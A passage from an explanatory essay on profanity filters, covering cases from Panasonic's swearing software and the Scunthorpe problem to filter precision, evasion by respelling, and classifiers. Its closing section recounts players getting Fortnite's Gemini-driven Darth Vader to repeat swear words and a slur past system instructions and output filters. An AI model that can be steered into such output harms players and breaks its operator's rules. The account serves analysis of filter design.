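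He put the list at around 100 words, counting variations, while Panasonic's figure was about 40. Olson may have counted each word once, without its variants, or Panasonic may have lengthened the list, since Salvador's copy was a revised version. One entry was the misspelling "PENUS", so Panasonic, unlike McIlroy, had blocked at least one spelling that a child might use by mistake or to get past the filter. But each added spelling was also another word that the faulty program could say aloud. The voice spelled out words in capitals letter by letter, apparently including "PENUS".

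Panasonic could have checked the children's words without storing a readable list. A program can convert each forbidden word to a number by a fixed calculation and store only the numbers. It then converts each typed word the same way and checks whether the result is on the list. If the synthesizer had read such a list aloud by mistake, it would have spoken only digits. This method takes little extra work, but the programmer has to anticipate that the list might leak.

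The company had no way to contact everyone who had bought the program, so it offered a free replacement to anyone who telephoned. SuperKids confirmed that the new version no longer swore, but found nothing on the packaging to distinguish it from the old one. Panasonic closed the division in March 1999, and a trade publication partly blamed the program for damaging the division's reputation.

### The saboteur who did not exist

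In October 1998, the activist group RTMark offered another explanation in a press release titled *Obscenity Hacker Comes Out*. The group said that a contract programmer had made the program swear on purpose, to protest against parents who let software raise their children, and that it had paid the programmer $1,000.

SuperKids' editor, Andrew Maisel, found this plausible because the fault affected only Macintoshes. Olson replied that Panasonic had written the software itself. She says in The Independent's *The cussing computer* that the company had tested Morise's work but "evidently we didn't test it well enough".

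People believed the sabotage story for a long time. The Obscuritory (2016) at first presented it as true. As late as March 2018, Game Developer's *How a 'bug' in an educational writing game cursed at children* (2018) said the fault "wasn't a bug". Four months later Igor Vamos, a co-founder of RTMark, admitted to Salvador that the group had made the story up. He said the bug had "such a deliberate appearance" that it would have been a shame not to add to it.

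The admission is weak evidence on its own, because it came from someone who had lied about the same matter. But it agrees with Panasonic's denials and with the recovered code, which showed no sign of tampering. The bug looked deliberate because it produced a well-chosen set of obscenities, which Morise had selected, rather than the noise or nonsense that a random fault would normally produce.

### My Friend Cayla

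The talking doll My Friend Cayla came with a similar safeguard. HuffPost (2015) reports that the doll's British distributor promised software to block hundreds of words unsuitable for children. Parents could add more words, and the doll's website gave "oranges" as an example.

The doll was in effect a Bluetooth headset for a phone app. Munro (2015), in *Making children's toys swear*, describes what security researchers found when they opened the app. It held ready-made answers to common questions, looked up others on Wikipedia, and had a list of about 1,500 "badwords". If a child's question or a Wikipedia reply contained one of them, Cayla said she did not want to talk about it.

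The researchers made the doll swear by changing the app's files. One of them, Gee, confirms in a later post, *New, easier ways to make My Friend Cayla swear* (2015), that they edited both the list of bad words and the answers. They could have left the list alone, because the filter did not check the ready-made answers. Panasonic's filter had the same gap. Both companies checked only text that came from outside the program.

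The manufacturer then encrypted the files. Lodge (2015), in *My Friend Cayla. Updated app; Updated security fails*, found the key inside the app and could still read and change the list, which now had 1,357 entries. Abertay University (2017) describes another successful attempt, after which the manufacturer said it already knew about the doll's weaknesses.

The Cayla doll is weaker evidence than Secret Writer's Society that a word list can do harm. The researchers wrote the swear words themselves, and they could have made a doll with no list swear just as easily. They also needed access to the phone. The filter may still have done some harm by persuading parents that the doll could not swear.

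According to Munro, the list included "gay marriage", so a child who used those words to ask Cayla about a relative's wedding would have got the same refusal as one who asked about a swear word. Somebody presumably chose to block that phrase, but a filter can also block innocent words that nobody put on its list.

### The town AOL renamed

In 1996 the American internet company AOL began offering its service in Britain. Residents of Scunthorpe, a town in the north of England, could not sign up because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscene word.

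A filter that matches substrings compares a four-letter entry with letters one to four of the name, then with letters two to five, and so on. In "Scunthorpe" it finds a match on the second comparison. A filter that matched whole words would have let the name through. AOL may have chosen substring matching because people often run words together in account names.

The shorter an entry is, the more often it matches innocent text by accident. If letters occurred at random and equally often, a given three-letter entry would match at about one position in 17,576 (26³), a four-letter entry at one in 456,976 (26⁴) and a six-letter entry at one in 309 million (26⁶). English is far from random, so some entries match much more often and others hardly ever. Many English swear words have only four letters, and a filter may check millions of names.

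AOL changed the town's name instead of telling the residents that the filter was wrong. Tedium (2016) recounts that customer support told one of them that, for signing in, the name now had an "o" in place of the "u". A spokeswoman told the local newspaper that the company had made the change while it worked on a solution.

Readers of RISKS Digest (1996), a long-running newsletter on computer failures, soon found problems with the new name. Flavian Wallis pointed out that the replacement letter turned the hidden English obscenity into a French one with the same meaning. Jack Campin recalled first seeing the English word in print in the early 1960s, in a play script that spelled it with the same "o", presumably to get it past the official theatre censor. He added that the "am" in "America" means the same thing in Turkish, which would have given AOL trouble with its own name.

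AOL was recommending respelling to customers who had no wish to swear. Hotmail did the same in 2004, when it told a man named Craig Cockburn to write the "o" in his surname as a zero. Respelling works for both innocent and offensive users, but innocent users have more to lose from it, because a respelled surname no longer matches the owner's passport, whereas a respelled swear word keeps its meaning.

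In May 2020, during a British political scandal, Twitter's pornography filter kept the name of Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, out of the site's list of popular topics for days, according to a Guardian report quoted in Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again*. Several misspellings of his name appeared in the list instead. Most people who typed them were probably just careless, but their posts contributed to a visible topic, while posts that spelled the name correctly did not.

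### Why most flags are wrong when offences are rare

Overblocking has causes beyond the unlucky names and careless programmers in stories like these. When offensive messages are rare enough, most of the messages a filter flags will be harmless, even if it seldom makes a mistake.

Suppose that users send a million messages, of which 1,000 are offensive. The filter catches 90% of the offensive messages and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the others. Then:

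- correct flags = 90% of 1,000 = 900
- wrong flags = 0.5% of 999,000 = 4,995
- precision = 900 / 5,895 = about 15%

About 85 of every 100 flagged messages are innocent, even though the filter classifies 99.5% of all messages correctly. In the table, the filter stays the same and only the number of offensive messages changes.

| Offensive messages per million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
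|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 4,500 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 5,000 | 2% |

In general, let p be the share of messages that are offensive, r the filter's recall and f the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. Then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

When p is small, the operator gains little precision by catching more offensive messages. If the filter in the example caught all 1,000 of them, its precision would rise only from 15% to 17%. To make half of the filter's flags correct, the operator would have to reduce wrong flags from 0.5% to 0.09% of harmless messages, and to make nine in ten correct, to 0.01%.

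An operator can have people check the flags before acting on them. At ten seconds each, 5,895 flags take more than 16 hours. A large company can afford that, but the checking helps only if reviewers correct the filter's mistakes. They may stop reading closely after hundreds of false alarms, and a reviewer who sees only one sentence without its context may have little more information than the filter had.

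The calculation also doesn't show who receives the wrong flags. A resident of Scunthorpe is refused on every attempt, while most customers never notice the filter. Heavy users also get more wrong flags than light ones. Someone who sends one harmless message a day through the filter in the example would get a wrong flag about every 200 days. Someone who speaks only by typing, and types 200 sentences a day, would get one every day on average.

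### A ban for saying "arse"

Joyce Esser, who lives in Britain, has motor neuron disease, which gradually takes away control of the muscles, including those used for speech. ElevenLabs, an AI company, built a copy of her old voice from recordings she provided. When she types a sentence, the computer says it in that voice.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Woman Made Her AI Voice Clone Say 'Arse.'* (2025) reproduces part of Jessica Hamzelou's MIT Technology Review report on Joyce, a woman who used an AI clone of her voice. Joyce typed a message telling someone she called "Hunnie" to "get your arse in gear", and added that she had better put her knickers on too. By her account, ElevenLabs warned her the next day about inappropriate language and told her not to do it again, and a human later banned her.

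Joyce contacted the company, which apologised and restored her account. According to the report, it is still not clear why ElevenLabs banned her. Her description of the warning suggests that the words themselves triggered it, but a person or program may instead have misread the idiom as abuse. A blocklist could have matched "arse", but so could a system that judged the whole sentence, so the case does not prove that a word filter was involved.

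Whatever flagged the message, the ban was a serious mistake. "Arse" is a mild word in Britain, and people often say worse to their families. If Joyce is right that a human banned her, human review did not prevent the error and may have turned a warning into a ban.

The penalty was also out of proportion. When the Phraser dropped a swear word, the visitor lost only that word and could still say it aloud. ElevenLabs cut Joyce off from a copy of her own voice, which she had thought was lost for good. Other synthesizers could have read what she typed, but none would have sounded like her. A company that supplies someone's everyday voice has a much weaker claim to decide what she says at home than AT&T's reasonable claim to control what its own machine said to strangers.

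### Swear words in communication aids

People who work with communication aids were arguing about such restrictions long before voice cloning. Specialists call these aids AAC, for augmentative and alternative communication. Some let people type whatever they like. Others offer a set of words or symbols, so a word that nobody has put in is missing, as it was from Speak & Spell.

Someone typing on a keyboard can get around a swear filter by respelling the word, but someone who chooses from symbols and cannot spell does not have that option. They can rephrase, but "I am angry" is not a substitute for a swear word. The filter therefore most restricts the people who have the fewest other ways to speak.

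PrAACtical AAC's *Video of the Week* (2022) says that professionals frequently censor the vocabulary of AAC users according to their own sense of what is proper. Webinar slides published by ISAAC (2022), an international society for AAC, make the same complaint and add that many adults and teenagers who use communication aids have no swear words or slang at all.

One argument for including the words is that swearing is a normal part of talking. In *Empowering AAC Users Through Access to Taboo, Slang, and Sexual Health Vocabulary*, the speech-language pathologists Brazas and Speaker-Christensen (2025) treat it as a matter of free expression. They argue that people need such words to show anger, joke and talk with others their own age, and that without them people may be "silenced, infantilized, or left vulnerable to abuse".

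The last of these dangers also underlies a separate argument that people need the words to report what others have done or said to them. ISAAC cites a 2003 study of 40 adults who used AAC, in which 45% had experienced crime or abuse. It adds that 28%, presumably five of the 18 victims, reported it to the police. In another project, between 73% and 88% of participants said they had no way to communicate about healthy sexuality and related topics.

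These figures show that the problem is serious, but not how much of it is due to missing words. The slides do not compare these victims with victims who can speak, many of whom also stay away from the police. A presentation by the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (2025) repeats the numbers from the same studies, so it adds no new evidence. The argument does not depend on the numbers, though, because someone who has no word for a body part will find it hard to say that another person touched it.

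The two arguments also apply to partly different words. Reporting an assault mainly requires plain names for body parts and actions, which a parent might accept while still objecting to swear words. To report verbal abuse, the victim may have to repeat exactly what the abuser said. Blocking every insult would protect other people from hearing those words, but it would also prevent the victim from quoting them.

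There are reasonable grounds for some limits. Illinois LEND's *Avoiding FOMO*, from a disability training programme, supports wider access but says there are no fixed rules. It asks professionals to consider the user's age, the boundaries of family and culture, and their own bias about what is "appropriate". Parents decide which words a speaking six-year-old may use at the table, and it is not obvious why a child with a communication aid should be treated differently. But parents cannot delete a word from a speaking child's vocabulary, as a filter can from a communication aid. The speaking child learns the word from friends and decides when to risk saying it.

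One compromise is to hide words without removing them. AbleNet's *Every Word Matters*, a device maker's explanation for parents, says each of the company's communication apps can hide vocabulary. It warns that removing words a child does not use now can limit what the child is able to say and learn later.

Hiding a word keeps it available, but somebody has to decide when to show it. A parent is the natural choice for a young child, but giving that control to an adult's carers is harder to justify. Brewster (2012), in *Saying the 'F word…in the nicest possible way'*, studied how a severely disabled man named Ralph communicated with his carers through symbol boards and electronic devices. An adult in that position may want to swear at his carers or complain about them, so they should not decide whether he has the words.

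## Stronger filters and what each one costs

McIlroy's filter at Epcot stopped the words on AT&T's list but missed their misspellings. Programmers have since tried to catch misspellings by comparing text with the list in other ways, replacing the list, and checking the finished speech. Nearly all of these methods also block some harmless messages that a plain list would allow.

Suppose again that "cake" is the forbidden word, and that five users type these messages:

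- "I like cake" (the exact word)
- "I like kayk" (a respelling)
- "I like ca ke" (a split word)
- "I like my cape" (an innocent near match)
- "I like the sweet thing with birthday candles" (a rephrasing)

A blocklist that matches whole words stops only "I like cake".

### Normalization

A filter can undo common disguises before it compares a message with the list. This takes normalization well beyond the capitals and punctuation that "speak" removed:

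1. The program replaces look-alike characters with the letters they resemble, so "c4k3" becomes "cake".
2. It strips accents, so "cáke" becomes "cake".
3. It reduces repeated letters to one, so "caaake" becomes "cake".
4. It removes punctuation and spaces, so "c.a.k.e" and "ca ke" both become "cake".

*Noise reduction and normalization of microblogging messages* (Laboreiro, 2018) reports on swearing at SAPO Desporto, a Portuguese sports site that rejected any comment containing one of 252 listed strings. In a random sample of 2,500 comments, users still swore in 560, and they disguised 544 of the 783 swear words. That share is high partly because the site had already rejected comments with the plain spellings. Of the 341 different spellings in the sample, 258 appeared only once, so adding each new one to the list would have achieved little.

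By Laboreiro's counts, the four steps would reverse at least 248 of the 544 disguises, or 46%. In another 111 cases, the user had replaced one letter with another, most often "c" with "k". Those two letters don't look alike, so a table of look-alikes wouldn't catch the swap, just as it wouldn't catch "kayk".

Each step also creates false matches. If an operator forbids "god" as an oath, the third step turns "good" into a forbidden word. The fourth step turns "the music a Kenyan band plays" into a string that contains "cake". The program could instead join only single letters, which would still catch "c a k e" but miss "ca ke".

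Symbols are ambiguous too. A 1 can stand for "i" or "l", so the program has to try both. Laboreiro reports that about 40% of the "@" signs in comments from the social news site Yahoo! Buzz were part of a disguised word. The rest had ordinary uses, such as e-mail addresses.

### Edit distance

A filter can also use edit distance, the number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one word into another. Stewart and colleagues used it to measure how far Instagram tags had moved from the originals. A filter that stops every word within one edit of "cake" catches "kake", "cakke" and "cak" without a table of disguises.

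A program finds the distance from "kayk" to "cake" by filling in a grid, with "kayk" down the side and "cake" along the top. Each cell holds the fewest edits needed to turn the letters of "kayk" up to that row into the letters of "cake" up to that column.

| | (none) | c | a | k | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| k | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| a | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| y | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
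| k | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The program starts with the top row and left column, then works out each remaining cell from its neighbours. It takes the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus one (a deletion), the cell to the left plus one (an insertion), and the cell diagonally above to the left, plus one if the two letters differ (a replacement). The answer, in the bottom right corner, is three edits, for example replacing the first "k" with "c", the "y" with "k" and the last "k" with "e".

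A limit of one edit therefore misses "kayk". A limit of three would catch it, but "like" is only two edits from "cake", so the filter would stop all five messages. Even a limit of one stops "cape" and more than fifteen other common words, including "make", "take", "came" and "care".

Sood, Antin and Churchill ran into this problem in a pilot test described in *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection*. Their program flagged "shirt" and first names such as Mike. They solved it by skipping any word that appeared in an English dictionary or a list of names. This keeps the filter from flagging "cape", but it also lets through any ordinary word that users adopt as a substitute, such as "hat" for "cake".

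A filter can combine normalization with edit distance. In a Twitter study described by Laboreiro, the program first removed repeated letters and replaced look-alike characters. It then accepted a match only if masking symbols in the word could explain the remaining edits. On 1,000 random tweets, it reached 99% precision and 72% recall. The strict rule probably explains the high precision, since a word with no masking symbols had to match exactly.

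### Phonetic codes

Letter-based methods rate "kayk" as quite different from "cake", although the two sound the same. Phonetic codes are meant to give words that sound alike the same short label.

The best-known phonetic code is Soundex, which clerks used in the early twentieth century to file surnames. It keeps the first letter of a word, drops the vowels along with H, W and Y, and replaces each remaining consonant with a digit for its group. For example, C, G, J, K, Q, S, X and Z all become 2. Soundex merges letters with the same digit if they were next to each other in the word, then adds zeros until there are three digits, so "cake" becomes C200.

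Soundex is a poor swear filter. If the banned word is "cake", which Soundex codes as C200, the respelling "kayk" gets through because Soundex keeps the first letter and codes it as K200. "Cough", "cash" and "chess" are also coded as C200, so the filter would block them. Turning the first letter into a digit as well would catch "kayk", but it would also block "juice", "kiss" and "quick".

Metaphone, a later code, follows English spelling more closely. It labels both "cake" and "kayk" KK, so it catches the respelling, and it gives "cash" and "chess" other labels. But it ignores vowels inside a word, so "cook", "kick" and "quick" are also KK. These codes were designed to find possible matches for a person to review, where a false match is a minor nuisance, but in a filter a false match blocks someone's message.

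### Comparing the synthesizer's own phonemes

A speech synthesizer's letter-to-sound rules already turn every message into phonemes, so the filter can check the phonemes before the voice speaks.

A phoneme filter stops a message if its phonemes match those of a forbidden word, so no respelling that produces the same phonemes can get past it.

A filter that checked phoneme codes would have needed little memory at Epcot. Each Votrax code took one byte, so twenty words of about five phonemes each would have needed some 100 bytes, compared with roughly 9,500 for a list of respellings. McIlroy would have had to treat the numbered variants of each vowel as equal, since two spellings of a word might produce slightly different codes.

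The filter has to use the same pronunciation rules as the synthesizer. If someone improves the synthesizer, its phonemes for forbidden words may change and the filter must recalculate them, which is much less work than rechecking hundreds of respellings.

The main drawback is that the filter also blocks harmless homophones, such as "bear" when "bare" is forbidden. The filter could exempt the spelling "bear", but then anyone could type "bear" to make the machine say "bare".

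### Why near-homophones still get through

A filter that blocks "cake" by exact phoneme matching allows "cape", which is k-EY-p. If the synthesizer's final consonants are unclear, listeners who expect "cake" might still hear it. The filter misses this because it checks only the phonemes the machine produces.

The obvious fix is to block any word within one phoneme of the forbidden word, which is edit distance applied to sounds. This catches "kkake", with its extra "k" sound, and "cape". It also stops "Kate", "case", "came", "bake", "lake", "make", "cook" and "kick". A better program would treat "p", "t" and "k" as similar and "b" as different from "k", so it would pass "bake" but still stop "cape" and "Kate".

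A filter that checks only phonemes cannot distinguish some evasions from innocent messages, whatever its threshold. If "cake" is forbidden, a boy can type "kape" to make the machine say something close to it, while a girl can type "cape" because she is wearing one. Both messages produce k-EY-p, so any rule that blocks his also blocks hers.

The designer of a filter faces a similar choice about pauses. A filter that ignores the silence between words will find the forbidden word "scream" in "ice cream", but one that takes the silence into account will miss "cup cake" when only "cupcake" is on the list.

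### Learning from labelled comments

All these methods still start from a list of words. A trained classifier starts from examples that people have labelled as offensive or harmless.

Two studies from 2012 compared the approaches on the same comments from Yahoo! Buzz. *Profanity use in online communities*, by Sood, Antin and Churchill, tested list-based filters, and the crowdsourcing paper added learned ones. The researchers drew 6,500 comments at random from the 1,655,131 that the site's users posted between March and May 2010. They paid 221 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to say whether each comment contained profanity, including disguised profanity. At least three people judged each comment, and the researchers dropped comments without two-thirds agreement. Of the 6,354 that remained, 9.4% contained profanity.

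The classifier was a support vector machine. It gives a weight to each word stem and each pair of neighbouring words, adds up the weights of those in a comment, and flags the comment if the total is high enough. Training chooses the weights that separate the two groups of labelled examples by the widest margin. If many forbidden comments contain "slice of cake", the pair "slice of" gets a higher weight, which helps the program flag "slice of kayk" even if that spelling never appeared in training. The higher weight also makes the program more likely to flag "slice of bread".

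| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Shared list from a forum software site | 64% | 20% |
| Longer list with slang that users contributed | 56% | 37% |
| Longer list, also matching words with the same stem | 53% | 40% |
| Longer list or edit distance | 55% | 42% |
| Classifier | 84% | 42% |
| Classifier, longer list or edit distance | 62% | 64% |
| Classifier, confirmed by the longer list or edit distance | 90% | 20% |

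The lists did badly. *Paper Reading #6* (2012), a student's summary of the first study, attributes this to deliberate and accidental misspellings and to symbols with more than one use. Laboreiro notes that the lists would have missed 25 of the 33 terms most closely tied to comments labelled profane. Yahoo! Buzz had no filter at the time, so many of these users were probably softening the words or spelling them for effect.

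The longer list was right about 91% of comments, roughly the same as a program that never flagged anything.

Edit distance raised the longer list's recall by only five percentage points. Adding the classifier raised it by another 22 points, because the classifier and the list caught largely different comments: each found 42% of the profane ones, but only about 20% were found by both. The full combination would catch about 140 more of the 600 or so profane comments than the best list alone, and would wrongly flag only about 20 more clean ones.

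Even so, it missed more than a third of the profanity. Sood and colleagues suggest using the 90% precision version to remove comments automatically and a high-recall version to flag comments for a moderator, though they could not get recall as high as they wanted. They point out that communities disagree about what counts as profane. A site could have its own comments labelled and train a classifier to its own standard. The labelling took five days in this case.

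The simpler way to adapt a filter is to let users add words to the list. Squire and Gazda (2015), in *FLOSS as a Source for Profanity and Insults*, warn that this catches new slang but also lets someone add a harmless word.

### How well language models detect coded language

Large language models are trained on far more text than any set of labelled comments contains, so they can recognise many disguises that nobody has listed for them. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 posts from Bluesky, a site similar to Twitter. Two trained annotators found coded language in 44.8% of these texts.

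The researchers asked three models to find the coded posts, with and without a description of eleven ways to hide a meaning. GPT-5.4 classified 78.5% of posts correctly without the description and 84.3% with it. Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 improved less, to about 83% each. Two older-style classifiers reached only 68% when their training examples excluded the search terms used to find the test posts, which is roughly what happens when users invent a new word.

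The table shows the share of coded posts that GPT-5.4 caught, by type of disguise.

| Disguise | Posts | Without description | With description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed characters | 151 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Sound-alike spelling | 331 | 64.7% | 76.4% |
| Rephrasing | 135 | 65.2% | 76.3% |
| Ciphers and similar codes | 63 | 58.7% | 95.2% |

The figure for rephrasing is the most important, because none of the list-based methods can catch rephrasing. The biggest improvement was for ciphers, which the team's other sets of descriptions mostly left out. The annotators sorted the disguises by the same eleven types, which may make the description look somewhat better than it is.

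The models also made many mistakes on harmless posts. Calculating from the overall scores, GPT-5.4, when given the description, caught about 77% of coded posts and wrongly flagged about 10% of the rest. At those rates, if only one post in 100 were coded, about 7% of its flags would be correct. The real figure might be higher, because the researchers deliberately included posts with suspicious-looking terms, which are harder to judge than ordinary chat.

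Coded posts are not always abusive, since people also use coded language to discuss their own health or sexuality without attracting attention. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore advise against punishing anyone solely because a coded-language detector flagged their post.

Performance in Chinese varied more. The three models scored between 63% and 81% with the description on 800 restaurant and other reviews from Google Maps, about half of them coded. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), another test on Chinese reviews, compared five models and found none best on every measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall but lower precision, while a small Qwen model had the highest precision.

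Two studies looked at hate speech. *Cracking the Code* (2025) found that telling language models about the types of coding consistently improved detection in both Chinese and English. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) describes extremists using the ordinary name Abdul as an insult to Muslims. A blocklist that included the name would also block sentences about a friend called Abdul, so a detector has to take the rest of the sentence into account.

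### Allowlists

An allowlist stops respellings but not rephrasing, and it also blocks everything the operator has not thought to permit.

Toontown Rewritten Wiki's *SpeedChat Plus* describes the chat filters in Disney's Toontown and in Toontown Rewritten, a later version run by fans. Players of the original could not type any number, in digits or in words. The fans' version permits most numbers up to 137 but leaves out some with a rude meaning. The fans who run it have also had to add slang, abbreviations and brand names to the permitted words one by one. Players cannot write in Arabic script because the filter accepts only the basic characters of an English keyboard.

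The game can suggest the nearest permitted word as a player types. This helps a player who has misspelled a word, but not one whose surname isn't on the list.

The table gives the results for the five messages. The sound-based filters use the rules that Wasser circulated, and the allowlist contains common English words except "cake".

| Filter | cake | kayk | ca ke | my cape | sweet thing with birthday candles |
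|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist, whole word | stopped | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Normalization, spaces removed | stopped | passes | stopped | passes | passes |
| Edit distance, up to one | stopped | passes | passes | stopped | passes |
| Soundex | stopped | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Metaphone | stopped | stopped | passes | passes | passes |
| Phonemes, exact match | stopped | stopped | passes | passes | passes |
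| Phonemes, up to one difference | stopped | stopped | passes | stopped | passes |
| Allowlist | stopped | stopped | stopped | passes | passes |
| Trained classifier | probably stopped | depends | depends | probably passes | depends |

The classifier's results depend on its training examples, so nobody can work them out by hand. Letting "ca ke" through is a mistake if the text appears on a screen, but not if a synthesizer reads it aloud, because the synthesizer says "kuh kee". An operator who runs normalization and exact phoneme matching together blocks the first three messages and lets the cape message through, but also gets the false matches of both methods.

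### Microsoft's patent on censoring speech

A filter can also check the finished audio, so the typed spelling doesn't matter. *Automatic censorship of audio data for broadcast* (Danieli, 2008), a patent that Microsoft filed in 2004, describes such a system. It was meant for human speech, especially in online games, where no company could hire enough censors to follow every conversation. The same check would work on a synthesizer's output.

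The system works in four steps:

1. A speech recogniser turns the sound into a network of possible phonemes, each with a probability and a start and end time.
2. The program searches the network for the phonemes of forbidden words. Alternatively, it first assembles likely words. For the phrase "please be quite sure", these include "plea", "speak", "white" and "shore".
3. It compares the probability of each match with a threshold.
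4. If the probability is higher, it alters that stretch of sound.

The threshold can vary with the audience, the time of day and the word. More offensive words get a lower threshold, so the system censors them on weaker evidence. Suppose "cake" is a forbidden word, and the recogniser assigns a probability of 60% to "cake" and 40% to "cape". The system lets the word through at a threshold of 70% but censors it at 50%. A variable threshold handles near-homophones more flexibly than a fixed list of phonemes, but at the lower setting the system still censors a speaker who said "cape".

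The system in the patent also lowers the threshold for anyone it often detects swearing. This makes sense for a habitual swearer, but the count can include false detections. If the system keeps mistaking someone's accented speech for swearing, it will lower that person's threshold and make even more mistakes.

The system can turn down the volume, cut the word, cover it with a bleep or replace it with something acceptable. It builds the replacement from phonemes in the speaker's earlier speech, so listeners may believe the speaker chose the milder word.

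Checking audio takes time, which is a problem in live conversation, and it doesn't catch rephrasing. *Microsoft Gets Patent for Patently Offensive Audio Content* (Simpson, 2008) reports that one online commenter congratulated Microsoft on expanding the vocabulary of swearing, since players would invent new words to fool the program.

### Moderators and penalties

Human moderators can recognise a rephrasing that isn't on any list, as the monitor in Petpet Park did, and they can ask what someone meant. Sood and colleagues note that human moderation works in some small communities, but that large ones produce far too many comments for moderators to handle. Letting users report one another spreads the work, but groups can collude to report someone they dislike.

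Unlike filters, penalties can make people stop trying, but only if those people have something to lose. A visitor to Epcot could swear at the Phraser and walk away, while a player with an account may care about keeping it.

The online game platform Roblox introduced automatic warnings in 2025. According to Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026), experiments with warnings and time-outs in text chat reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties after abuse reports by 6%. These effects are small, but they amount to many messages on a platform of Roblox's size. Some of the drop in filtered messages may have come from users switching to disguises the filter missed, though the fall in penalties suggests that behaviour improved somewhat.

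A wrongful penalty harms the user much more than a wrongly blocked word does, as Joyce Esser's ban showed. An operator who combines penalties with a sensitive filter therefore needs a quick way for people to appeal.

### Rewording rude messages on Roblox

Roblox used to replace forbidden text with hash marks. In March 2026 it began using AI to reword profanity instead. In the company's example, "Hurry tf up!" becomes "Hurry up!" Everyone in the chat sees a notice that the system has changed the message, and the sender can still face a penalty for repeated swearing.

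When a filter correctly catches a forbidden word, rewording the message does less harm than replacing it with hash marks, because the other players still get the useful part, such as a warning about a monster. Rewording may also give people less reason to look for a respelling, since their friends understand them anyway. But someone who wants others to see the swear word has as much reason as before.

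When the filter is wrong, rewording may do more harm than hash marks, because hash marks only leave a gap, while a bad rewording makes the sender appear to say something they didn't. The notice helps if readers pay attention to it. Roblox admits that the system will not always reword messages perfectly. Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat* predicts that the feature will be controversial.

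Roblox also changed how it detects offensive text. Fixed rules let it respond to news events within minutes, and small specialised models check messages as people type them. When the small models' results are uncertain, a much larger model checks the message in context. Very large models are too slow to check every message, and they often flag harmless text. Roblox says the combination is better at detecting leetspeak and has cut the amount of personal information that gets past the filter to a twentieth of what it was.

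### Limits on sharing in Tomodachi Life

Nintendo took almost the opposite approach in *Tomodachi Life: Living the Dream*, a Switch game released in April 2026. Players create characters called Miis and type lines for them to speak. An earlier game in the series had a word filter. Gfinity Esports' *Tomodachi Life* (2026) reports that players of the new game's demo found no filter on the characters' names or speech.

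Instead, Nintendo limited how players can share pictures of the game. Its *Information Related to Image-Sharing Features in Tomodachi Life* explains that "out-of-context scenes may be misunderstood", and acknowledges that some players will find the limits restrictive. The limits apply only to sharing (Siliconera, 2026), so players can still create what they like at home.

With limited sharing and no word filter, the game is in much the same position as Magnavox's talking cartridge, though Nintendo does not say that the sharing limits replaced the filter. The person who types a rude sentence hears it, perhaps with family or friends in the room, but strangers mostly do not. Players don't need to respell or rephrase anything, because there is no list of forbidden words to get past.

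The limits also burden players who share harmless pictures, since a picture of two characters eating cake is restricted in the same way as an obscene one. They make sharing less convenient but don't prevent it, because anyone can film the television with a phone and post the recording.

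## Word filters in AI voices and chatbots, and how far the old lesson carries

On May 16, 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its online game Fortnite. Players who defeated the Star Wars villain could recruit him, then hold down a button to speak to him. He answered in the voice of James Earl Jones, the actor who had played him and had died the year before. Disney, which owns the character, said it and Epic had consulted Jones's family closely.

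According to PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the text of each reply, and ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 converted it to speech. ElevenLabs is the company that banned Joyce Esser after she typed "arse".

Fortnite's AI Darth Vader went live at 7 am Eastern time. By 8:30, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025), people were sharing a clip in which he repeated a streamer's swear words while telling her that such vulgarity was unbecoming. Forty minutes later, someone posted a clip in which he appeared to use a homophobic slur.

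### What Epic's filters missed

Epic had expected players to try this. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* describes three layers of control:

1. Gemini has safety settings that Google's customers can adjust.
2. Epic wrote system instructions, which tell the model how to behave in every conversation.
3. Epic added filters to stop replies that broke its rules or could harm players.

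People who searched the game's files found some of the instructions, which prohibited romantic and sexual language, politics and several other subjects. *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (GamesRadar+, 2025) quotes one of them, that Vader should "never say or repeat any offensive word". He repeated the streamer's words anyway. An instruction makes a model less likely to write something, but it does not check what the model has written. The filters were meant to check the output, and they let the words through. Epic has not published how the filters worked, so it is unclear whether any of them compared words with a list.

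Epic said it had fixed Vader's swearing within 30 minutes of its happening in the game. PC Gamer puts the public announcement at 11:19, nearly three hours after the clip began to circulate, but Epic may have announced the fix late. If Epic's timing is right, the fix was in place by 9:00, about ten minutes before the slur clip appeared. The fix addressed the swear word, and the slur was a different word. Epic then made a second fix, explaining that Vader had been replying to that player's prompt and "should not respond that way" in future. Kotaku reports that players kept finding ways to make him say slurs after Epic had patched the swearing.

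### Vader and the Phraser

Like McIlroy's list at Epcot, Epic's filters let the machine say swear words that they were presumably meant to stop. The two machines were otherwise quite different.

| | Phraser | Darth Vader |
|---|---|---|
| Who composed the words | the visitor | Gemini, in reply to the player |
| Controls | a list of perhaps twenty words | model settings, instructions and filters |
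| How the operator could learn of a failure | complaints | player reports and clips online |
| Known fixes after opening | none | two on the first day |

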